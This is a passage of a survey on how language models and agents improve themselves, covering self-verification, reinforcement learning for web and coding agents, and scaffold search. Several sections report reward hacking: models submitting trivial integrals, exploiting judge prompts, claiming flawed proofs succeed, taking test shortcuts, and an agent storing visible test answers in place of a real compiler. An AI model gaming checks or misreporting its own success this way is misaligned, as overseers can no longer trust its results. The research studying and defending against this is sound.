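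In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) seem to contradict the result on trivia. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could judge a proposed answer. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to state the facts, and their judging also declined less when they were later trained on unrelated facts.

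The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while the earlier study filtered answers the model had written. Filtering cannot help if the model recognises the right name but never produces it. Davidson and colleagues also found that models retrained on a changed fact began to give the new answer but often still accepted the old one. An agent that uses such a model to check its notes could approve outdated ones.

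Even where a gap exists, it can shrink as a model trains on its own answers. When Song, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers to school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The chance of finding at least one correct answer in a large sample also fell, perhaps because the models had filtered out correct answers that they rarely gave.

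### Testing an antiderivative

Integration has a large gap, and a computer can do the checking. To integrate a function f, one looks for an antiderivative F, a function whose slope at every point is f. Finding one can take a clever substitution or several techniques in combination. Testing a proposed F is mechanical, because over any interval where f is continuous,

F(b) − F(a) = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

A computer can estimate the right-hand side from the values of f, without a formula for F. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a program picks five random points between −10 and 10 and compares the two sides over a short interval around each. It accepts the answer if the two sides agree to within 1% on all five intervals.

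The function f(x) = x cos x has the antiderivative x sin x + cos x. A model that gets one sign wrong might propose x sin x − cos x. The integral of f from 1 to 1.1 is about 0.052, but the proposed formula gives 0.226, so the program rejects it.

Early in the project, models learned to pass even this test by submitting trivial answers such as the integral sign itself, presumably because an unevaluated integral always agrees with itself. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

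A reliable test is also no use in group-relative training if the model fails every time. LADDER therefore has the model write easier variants of each problem, then easier variants of those. Starting from ten integrals, the researchers generated about 5,000 variants and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them. Its accuracy on 100 other integrals rose from 1% to 82%. When the model was trained on the ten originals alone, its accuracy never rose above 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps. The starting accuracy was low because the researchers chose integrals that the model could not solve, but the difference between the two runs is strong evidence that the variants mattered.

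They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen 2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee. Its score rose from 50% to 73%. Practising on variants of each question it still got wrong raised the score to 90%. Simonds and Yoshiyama call this further stage TTRL, but it is unrelated to the majority-vote method of the same name. In this stage, a question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point in 100 training steps, so the 90% is not comparable with an ordinary exam score.

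### Replacing the test with an opinion

LADDER checks answers with a calculation, so its verdicts don't depend on the model's own judgment, as they would if the model graded each answer by reading it.

A model's judgment can still be a useful training signal when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained the same distilled Qwen model on integration problems but replaced the numerical test with GPT-4o's judgment. The model's score on the Integration Bee exam rose from 50% to 67%, compared with 73% under LADDER. The exam has only 20 questions, so the two results differ by little more than one question, and the model trained with GPT-4o was still improving when the researchers stopped the run to save money. GPT-4o itself scored 42% on the exam, lower than the Qwen model's score before this training.

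Training was less successful when a model judged its own work. An ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B improved by 8%, to a score of 43%, and then levelled off. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model, and the researchers suspect its limitations held back further progress.

Simonds and colleagues also tried self-judging on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 28, one solution is 4 × 6 + 7 − 3. There are 7,680 ways to order four numbers and insert operations and brackets, though many are equivalent, so finding a solution can take a long search, while checking one takes a few calculations. But a careless judge might wrongly accept 4 × 7, which equals 28 but leaves two numbers unused. The researchers tried four prompts for the judge, and the model being trained learned to exploit three of them. With the most explicit prompt,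 it improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the answers.

He et al. repeated the Countdown experiment to compare self-verification with the confidence rewards they had found to collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, tested them on another 1,000, and compared three rewards: the model's own verdict, trajectory-level entropy, and the correct verdict from a program. Both models did much better with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong answers that passed its own checks. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

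The recovery is encouraging, but the verdicts' accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%, which is low for a yes-or-no judgement. The prompt also mattered, as the smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and passed 80% with both prompts.

He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, and argue that such checks stay reliable however capable the model becomes. That is true of a compiler, but in this experiment a language model did the arithmetic and gave the verdict, so it was not guaranteed to stay accurate as the answers changed.

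### Training a model to find flaws in proofs

A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose can't be checked with a numerical test, and its conclusion can be correct even when its reasoning is flawed. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The models needed further training before checking a proof was easier for them than writing one.

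They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of these as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and give it a score s′, with the reward

1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score. This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's reports, and the team used those grades to train a second checker, a meta-verifier, which tests whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier itself supplied those quality ratings, so they may partly reflect what it had taught the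 verifier to write.

The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, this model tended to declare success even when the verifier could easily find errors. The researchers made honest assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of self-score) · (quality of self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect receives a reward of 0. If it correctly explains why the proof fails, it receives up to 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. This gives the model a reason to admit that a proof fails, and a much stronger reason to fix it.

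As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team generated many verifier reports on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not rest on the model's evaluation of its own work. Producing the proofs took a great deal of computation, with a pool of 64 proofs per problem, 64 checks of each, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

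DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence here that a model can learn to judge its own work well. But its verifier learned this skill from expert scores, and automatic labelling then extended it.

### What a guarantee of self-rewarding covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for models that train repeatedly on their own rewards. In its analysis, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. This reward is simpler than the written verdicts in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and closer to the confidence rewards that sharpen a model.

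Let y* be the response the current model considers most likely. After T rounds with n training examples each, the theorem limits how often the model still gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

κ₀ describes the starting model. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response, so an unsure model has a large κ₀. The number c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its favourite response to any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as the rounds continue, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model overcoming a poor start.

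The theorem guarantees confidence in y*, whether or not y* is correct. A model that starts out slightly favouring a wrong date and ends up giving it 99% of the time therefore satisfies the guarantee.

It also assumes that the starting model has a clear favourite for every prompt and that the family of models under study contains the ideal result of each update. Since c covers the starting model too, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that stays. For given values of c and γ, extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. For long responses, c can also be tiny. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 28,500, and the bound is then uninformative unless n is very large.

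### Inspecting the finished work

An agent's work often leaves something to examine, such as a spreadsheet, a customer record or a sent message. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an Actor attempts the task and an Evaluator uses tools to check the result, opening the resulting files or querying the software the Actor was using. An editing step then uses the findings to propose changes to the instructions for both. The system changes only the scaffold, and it does so within a single task, without benchmark scores or reference answers. The next task starts afresh.

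One task required a budget workbook with consistent totals. The Evaluator first checked only labels and headers, which would be present even if every figure were wrong. It later read the expense and revenue cells, whose values can show whether the totals add up. Inspecting the file shows what it contains, regardless of what the model believes. Rereading the Actor's own account could not settle the question, because the account might include a total that the Actor intended to enter but never did.

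Inspection can also reveal how to do the task. In a marketing task, the Actor missed a way to retrieve a contact sheet, and the Evaluator found it. The system added the method to the Actor's instructions, along with a check for future claims that a file was unavailable.

The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first two columns give the share of tasks passed on office workflows and banking customer service, respectively. The third gives an average rubric score for professional documents.

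| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Best competing method without external feedback | 33.7% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
| Verify by Doing, no new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Verify by Doing, Evaluator never changes | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
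| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| A different search, guided by benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Much of the improvement over a single attempt came from making six attempts and choosing among them. Inspection added between 1.9 and 3.5 points, and letting the Evaluator change added between 1.3 and 2.4. Both gains are about as large as the variation between the three runs of each method, though they appeared on all three sets of tasks.

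A separate test gives clearer evidence that the checking improved. Lin, Chen and colleagues had the initial and final Evaluators choose from the same six outputs for each AutomationBench task. The final Evaluator's choices had a pass rate 4.6 points higher, and because the outputs were identical, the whole difference came from better selection.

The Evaluator can misinterpret what it finds. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for the date of a business transaction and chose an output that failed. The Actor and Evaluator run on the same model, so they may misread evidence in the same way. The method also needs tasks that the agent can repeat from a clean state, which rules out many irreversible actions. It can miss effects that appear only later.

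## Learning from what happens in an environment

Training can use the same kind of evidence that the Evaluator found in the finished workbook. The agent acts, the environment responds, and the outcome determines which actions become more likely.

### From one attempt to an update

Suppose the calendar agent has to fix the function that treats 1900 as a leap year. Its first action is to open a file, and the environment returns the file's text as an observation. The agent then chooses its next action with that text in its context. After several rounds, it edits the function and submits a patch. A program then runs the project's tests and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

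Group relative policy optimisation needs several attempts at the same task, each starting from a fresh copy of the project. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, write the advantage of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (Gᵢ − mean(G)) / std(G)

where Gᵢ is the attempt's total reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. In the earlier example, where two of eight patches worked, the standard deviation is about 0.43.

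| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that pass | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 6 that fail | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in it, but not to the observations. It also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. With a limit of 20%, training stops reinforcing a token in a passing attempt once the token's probability is 1.2 times its value when the agent made the attempt.

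Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. If seven pass, each has an advantage of 0.38 and the one failure has −2.65. Every advantage is zero if all eight pass, which wastes some computation, or if all eight fail, which leaves the agent with no help on a task it still cannot do.

For an agent that solves a task with probability p, a group of eight contains both outcomes with probability

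1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

That is 99% when p is 0.5 and 57% when p is 0.1, but only 8% when p is 0.01.

A single advantage also covers the whole attempt. If the agent finds the right file and then botches the edit, training discourages both steps. Some systems therefore add a critic, a second network that estimates the chance of success, V, at each point. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, use one to train agents that operate websites. Before the last step, their formula for an action's advantage comes to

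A = ½ (V_after − V_before) + ½ (R − V_before)

where R is the final outcome. Suppose finding the right file raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. If the attempt succeeds, that step's advantage is 0.5. If it fails, the two halves cancel and the advantage is zero, so a good step in a failed attempt goes unpunished. This works only as well as the critic's estimates, which it has to learn from the same outcomes.

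### What decides that an attempt succeeded

Software projects often come with tests, which makes them convenient for this kind of training. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 817 tasks from real bug reports and feature requests, each with a working copy of the project. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct attempted the tasks, and the researchers ran tests on each attempt. When an attempt failed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a hint and the agent tried again. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to make passing attempts more likely than failing ones.

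Besides practising, the agent had help from Claude, which saw the correct patch when it wrote the hints. The training data also included some of Claude's own attempts. The trained model solved 22.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, and 19.8% when trained without the hinted attempts. Fine-tuning on passing attempts, without hints or preference pairs, gave 20.8%. Da and colleagues put the uncertainty of each main score at about 3.5 points, so it is unclear how much the preference training added.

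Few websites come with tests, so WebRL trains a reward model that reads the instruction, the list of actions, and the final page. If the model gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO", the attempt counts as a success. The system also writes new tasks modelled on ones the agent failed. It keeps those the critic scores between 0.05 and 0.75, which removes most tasks that are too hard or already easy. GPT-4o then discards tasks the websites cannot support.

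Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, needs no human-written tasks. One model writes small programs as puzzles and then solves them, for example by predicting a program's output. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the right answer. The model gets a higher reward for writing puzzles that it solves only occasionally, and no reward for those it always or never solves.

The interpreter can verify only what a program does. If the model used the faulty calendar function as a puzzle, the interpreter would return the function's actual output, including the wrong weekdays. Training on that answer would make the model better at tracing code but would not correct its error about leap years.

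| System | Model and test | Before | After | Training material | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-RLVR | Qwen-2.5-72B on SWE-bench Verified | 9.4% | 22.4% | 817 tasks, 8,186 attempts, 10 hours on 32 H100 processors | Unit tests |
| WebRL | Llama-3.1-8B on WebArena-Lite | 4.8% | 42.4% | Tasks generated in phases from earlier failures | A trained reward model |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, average over coding and maths tests | 40.2% | 50.4% | Puzzles the model wrote | A Python interpreter |

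WebRL's agent went from solving 8 of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, which cover five kinds of website, to solving 70. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested the released model and found that it solved 64 tasks (38.8%). The benchmark has its own scoring, so these results do not depend on scores from the reward model used to train the agent.

Web training still relies heavily on model judgement. In *Weblica* (2026), GPT-4o decides whether an attempt succeeded, and it agrees with human evaluators 88% of the time. When successes are rare, this level of accuracy can still leave a large share of rewards going to failures. Suppose GPT-4o misjudges 12% of both successes and failures. If 20 of every 100 attempts succeed, it rewards about 18 of them along with about 10 failures, so 65% of its rewards go to real successes. If only 5 succeed, just 28% of its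 rewards do.

The update can be very simple. *WebGym* (2026) describes training that discards failed attempts and makes the actions in successful ones more likely. ReST-EM does the same with correct solutions, but WebGym's agent collects new attempts as it learns. This training raised success on WebGym's test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%.

### Practising in a simulator

Some systems replace the environment with a model. In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues train a second language model alongside the agent to predict which page will follow an action. This model then acts as a virtual web server where the agent can practise. They report a gain of about 10% over earlier self-training web agents.

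A simulator can give the agent situations it has not met on real sites, without the risk of placing a real order. But the simulator's errors accumulate over a task. Qi and colleagues put the average WebArena solution at about ten steps. If a simulator predicts each page correctly 95% of the time, it gets all ten right in only about 60% of attempts. It may also accept an order for a product that is out of stock in the real shop. The agent then learns from a success that could not have happened, and even a perfect judge could not detect the error from the simulated pages.

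Agent-RLVR and Absolute Zero depend least on a model's judgement because they check each result by running code. WebRL uses a model to judge what happened on real web pages. With a learned simulator, a model also generates the outcome being judged.

### Keeping the scaffold changes that score well

Measured outcomes can also guide changes to the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, uses a benchmark score in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. It keeps an archive of coding agents, all built on the same unchanged language model. In each round it picks one, usually favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines a record of its failures and edits its own code, and the system then tests the edited agent on programming tasks.

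The archive keeps new agents that can still edit code, even when they score lower than their parents, because a change that hurts performance at first may become useful when combined with a later one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used for testing, up from 20.0%, and its score on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Its improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that compared several patches before submitting one. The system used benchmark tasks to judge which agents were promising, so part of the gain could come from selecting agents that happened to suit those tasks.

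AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind also introduced in 2025, applies a similar search to programs that people want improved. Gemini models propose edits, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and later proposals build on the better programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method requires. Anyone can check this by expanding the algebra. Another program it found recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling.

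AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs that are not part of AlphaEvolve, so the term "self-improving" fits it only loosely. One exception is a piece of code used to train Gemini, whose models AlphaEvolve uses. AlphaEvolve made that code faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) examines whether training can move a scaffold's gains into the model. The researchers used 48 WebArena-Lite tasks to improve a scaffold for Qwen3.5-9B, and the gain came from showing the model two full web pages instead of one. They then trained the model's weights and tested it on the other 117 tasks. Under both scaffolds, the trained model scored within about 4 points of the untrained one, less than the 6.4-point difference they required.

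On another benchmark, where the accepted edits had changed the agent's prompts and tools, training did carry over the gain. The difference makes sense because training can teach a model to act as though it had better instructions but cannot supply a page missing from its context. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, so this is a plausible rule of thumb rather than an established result.

### Learning from attempts that fail

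Agents rarely succeed at long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task in 11% of attempts, and at 60% per step, it succeeds in fewer than 1%. One remedy is to give the agent hints, which in Agent-RLVR raised the average number of successes across 817 tasks from 138 to 165, though most tasks remained unsolved.

RetroAgent instead gives partial credit for failed attempts. After each attempt, the agent reviews what it did and produces three things: an estimate φ of how much of the task it completed, a prediction of whether it succeeded, and a written lesson. The estimate earns a bonus

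R_int = max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts reached on that task. Suppose the agent has to buy a pink shirt, and its best group so far succeeded 25% of the time. It finds the right shirt, buys it in blue, and gives itself 0.6 for progress. The bonus is 0.35. Once a group reaches 75%, the same mistake earns nothing.

The bonus lets training distinguish between failures, so a group with no successes can still be useful. But it also brings back self-evaluation, so an agent that gives itself 0.9 for the blue shirt gets a larger bonus without doing any better.

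The system stores the lessons in a memory for later attempts. It chooses among them based on how similar their original tasks are to the new one, how often they preceded success, and how rarely it has used them. The agent receives lessons in only half of the attempts in each group, so it continues to explore without them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

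| Training signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward | 66.9% |
| Task reward with discounting | 74.7% |
| Discounting and a bonus based only on task success | 75.0% |
| Discounting and the agent's progress estimates | 79.7% |
| Discounting and written lessons | 78.6% |
| All parts, reflection not trained | 78.9% |
| All parts, reflection trained | 82.3% |

Discounting alone, without reflection, provides 7.8 points of the 15.4-point headline gain, or about half. The method gives every step of an attempt the same reward, then adds these up with less weight on later steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a successful attempt with ten steps gets a total of 8.0 times the reward, while one with five steps gets 4.5 times. Longer successes therefore earn more, which might help in a shop where careful agents check colour and size before buying.

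Reflection accounts for the other 7.6 points, or 4.2 if the agent is not trained to reflect. Combining estimates with lessons did no better than using estimates alone until the researchers also trained the agent to reflect. Most of these scores vary by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

Lessons could also reduce success, which fell to 70.1% when the system chose them only by similarity and to 69.5% when it also considered their past usefulness. Only the version that also tried rarely used lessons did better than discounting alone. After training, the best agent still succeeded 77.1% of the time without its memory, so it had learned some of the lessons' content.

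As the agent got better at shopping, its predictions of its own success became less accurate without training on these predictions. Multiplying the task reward by 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong kept them accurate. This result may be less impressive than it seems, because if a failed attempt has a task reward of zero, the agent gets no reward for correctly predicting failure. Training would then favour predicting success every time, and that prediction automatically becomes more accurate as the agent succeeds more often.

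The full system also beat training on task rewards alone in three other environments. The success rate rose from 77.3% to 95.6% on household tasks in a text-based world, from 11.2% to 38.3% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and from 39.3% to 48.2% on Minesweeper. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, trained reflection scored 24.5% on Sokoban, compared with 39.1% for untrained reflection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act.

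### Expensive practice and forgotten skills

Each attempt needs a running environment, such as a browser or a container with the right software, and the agent may have to wait for it at every step. Running agents is expensive even without training them, and Zhao and colleagues spent about $38,900 on 2,046 runs for SpecBench. Da and colleagues kept Agent-RLVR simpler by collecting all the attempts before training began, although they expect training on fresh attempts would work better.

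*OpenWebRL* (2026) describes training on live websites. The main experiments used only small models because of the expense. Small models often know too little about websites to get started, so the researchers first fine-tuned theirs on a stronger model's attempts. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared different starting points and also found this kind of imitation important. An agent's final score may therefore depend a good deal on demonstrations it did not produce.

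Training on new tasks can also erase old skills. WebRL limits this by comparing the new policy π with the policy π_old from the previous phase. For each action, it trains towards

log(π / π_old) = A / β

which is the same exponential adjustment that majority-vote training makes, with the action's advantage in place of the vote. If A is 0.5 and β is 1, the target is 1.65 times the action's old probability. Raising β to 5 reduces that to 1.11 times. The system also mixes in actions from earlier successes, choosing those to which the model gives a probability between roughly 50% and 95% per token. This leaves out what it already knows well and what it still finds too difficult.

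These safeguards apply to situations that come up in training. A model might keep its skill with websites while getting worse at translation, and a web benchmark would not show the decline.

### Tests, rubrics, users and agents as rewards

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites one study in which a larger set of tests exposed faulty programs that had passed the original tests, and another that found incorrect patches among those accepted by SWE-bench. It also cites evidence that some tests are so strict that they reject valid solutions.

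In *The Verification Horizon*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team study four kinds of reward for coding agents. They judge each by whether it is practical to use at scale, how much of the user's intention it captures, and whether it stays reliable as the agent improves. They argue that most existing methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover little of what a user wants. Human experts are accurate and hard to fool but too slow to use at scale.

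| What decides | Measure | Comparison | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor for shortcuts | Legitimate passes on three SWE-bench versions | 40.2% without the monitor | 60.5% |
| A rubric judge that sees the web page in use | Human evaluation of web pages | 78 before fine-tuning | 84 |
| Users' replies | SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% when imitating all replies equally | 59.8% |
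| An agent that inspects the code | Building whole projects | 21.6 with randomly chosen data | 23.5 |

These were separate experiments with different models and baselines, so the table cannot rank the four rewards.

For the first, a language model checked whether each task had clear instructions and suitable tests. Tasks that the agent never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a group of eight failures may mean that the task is faulty rather than hard. Removing the faulty tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

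The monitor penalised attempts that passed the tests by finding a shortcut instead of fixing the bug. Without it, 68.8% of attempts passed, 40.2% legitimately and 28.6% through shortcuts. With it, the total fell to 61.1%, but legitimate passes rose to 60.5% of attempts. An engineer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. A pass counted as legitimate if the monitor found no shortcut, so any shortcut it missed inflates the 60.5%. To reduce this risk, the researchers regularly reviewed new attempts and updated the monitor to catch the shortcuts they found.

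Tests are a poor measure of whether a web page looks good or is easy to use. The team first had models judge the code and screenshots against a rubric, but the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer code. They then had a program click, scroll and fill in forms, and gave a recording of this to the judge, which was still a model applying a rubric but now had evidence of whether the buttons worked. Scores on new tasks were higher with this judge, and the code stayed about the same length.

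Users know best what they wanted, but they rarely say so directly. In one study, a model labeled 535,737 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Apart from opening requests, 76.6% of users' messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people usually respond to good work by asking for the next thing. The best method made responses that drew approval more likely and those that drew complaints less likely, which raised the success rate on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

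Discarding the work that users complained about lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving that work 80% of its normal weight raised it to 44.4%. A response that draws a complaint may still contain many useful steps. This reward also depends on a model's judgement, because a model has to decide whether a message such as "try the other file" is a complaint.

For whole projects built from a written specification, the evaluator was an agent that inspected the code and ran its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, or repaired the project before grading it. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects, as measured by the original project's tests, 67.4% of the time, but adding more rules made it worse.

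Training on projects that this evaluator approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for an equal number chosen at random. But training on all the projects, about twice as many, gave 24.8, so the evaluator mainly saved computation. For reinforcement learning, its scores would also have to separate good projects from mediocre ones, because a strict evaluator that gives everything a low mark leaves the agent with as little to learn from as a group of eight failures.

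### Visible tests and hidden tests

The difference between passing tests and working properly tends to grow with the size of the program. SpecBench measures it on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see and run one set of tests, which mostly check features one at a time. A hidden set checks whether the features work together, as the specification says they must. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

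Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Program length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so some short programs had large gaps and some long ones had small gaps.

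One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Each type of query worked separately, but a query that joined two tables could not then group the results by a column from the second, which caused the hidden tests to fail. Most cases were like this one and deliberate exploits were rare, though Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking. A gap can also mean that the agent tried to build a coherent program and failed. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits that explanation.

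Showing the agent more tests had mixed effects. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9. For a C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and for several other tasks it barely changed. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has not been told that the work matters.

Giving agents more time to revise their programs did not reliably close the gap either, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. In one search, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version just stored the answers to the visible tests, so it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search selected this version because only the visible score counted.

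## Deciding when to update and whether to keep the result

An agent that changes itself has to decide whether to start an update and then whether to keep the result. The search that swapped a real C compiler for a program of stored answers made the second decision by keeping whichever version passed more of the visible tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats the two decisions as separate stages of an improvement cycle, which starts by diagnosing a weakness, then proposes and evaluates changes, and ends by installing the ones that pass.

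Starting an unnecessary update wastes some computation, but keeping a bad one can make the agent worse on every later task, and the next update then starts from that weaker agent. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for keeping an update than for starting one.

### What starts an update

The simplest trigger for an update is a schedule. ReST-EM starts each round when the previous one ends, whether or not the model has shown a weakness.

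Updating only after a failure is more selective. WebRL, for example, generates new practice tasks modelled on the ones its agent failed. But this works only if the failure is detected. The calendar function had always given wrong weekdays for early 1900, but no test covered that year, so the error didn't trigger an update until a user complained.

Uncertainty can trigger an update before anyone knows the outcome. The system compares the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers and starts an update when no answer is clearly more probable than the rest.

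Disagreement between checkers is another warning sign. If two checkers give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on the same patch, one of them must be wrong. Suppose one errs on 10% of patches and the other on 20%, independently. Out of 100 patches, they will disagree on about 26, including 8 of the first checker's 10 errors. On the other two, both checkers are wrong, so they agree and the errors go unnoticed. If the second checker is a copy of the model that wrote the patch, it may make all the same mistakes as that model, and then its agreement is very weak evidence that the patch is correct.

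### Training for a single request

In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) based a method on the uncertainty trigger and tested it on tool use. In this task, an agent reads a request and a list of functions, then must call the right function with the right inputs.

The system first measures how sure the model is. It takes the probability the model gives to each available function, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and subtracts the second-highest from the highest:

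u = p₁ − p₂

If the calendar agent gives 0.70 to a function that looks up weekdays, 0.25 to one that counts the days between dates, and 0.05 to a third, then u is 0.45. The system starts an update when u is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.95.

Next, the model is given the request without the correct answer and writes a practice example. The example consists of a similar request and the function call the model predicts would answer it. The main experiments used only one example per request.

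The system then trains the model on this example for five passes, storing the changes in a small set of extra weights. It answers the original request with the updated model, then discards the extra weights. Nothing carries over to the next request, so the system lacks the persistence that Gao and colleagues require of a self-evolving agent. But the reset also means that a bad update can spoil only one answer, so the system can work without an acceptance rule.

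Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 60.1%. When the much stronger GPT-5-mini wrote the practice examples, the average was only about one point higher. On SealTool, one of the four benchmarks, the method scored 72.4%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on about 13,000 examples. The table shows how the threshold affected the results on SealTool's 294 test requests.

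| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | – | 0 | 66.4% |
| 0.35 | 42% | 9% | 51 | 68.1% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 53% | 190 | 72.4% |
| Update on everything | 100% | 100% | 294 | 73.5% |

With the trigger set at 0.95, it caught nearly all the errors, but the model would have handled more than half of the flagged requests correctly. An update raises the time for a request from 1.8 to 7.3 seconds, not counting the time to load and save files.

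The method can miss confident errors. At a threshold of 0.35, 58% of the wrong answers had too wide a margin to start an update. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut this to 4%, but a model that confidently treats every fourth year as a leap year may have no second answer close to its first. The margin also covers only the choice of function, so an agent can confidently pick the right function, give it the wrong date, and never trigger an update. When an update does start, the same model writes the practice answer and may repeat its mistake there.

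Finding the uncertain cases may matter less than the system's design implies, because updating only on requests where the model was confident also raised accuracy, to 70.1%. Since the system resets after each update, the gains from confident and uncertain requests should add up to the gain from updating on every request. They total almost 10 points, but updating on every request gained about 7, so these comparisons are quite noisy. Practice with the output format probably accounts for some of the improvement, as it did for Self-Instruct.

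### Who designs the learning loop

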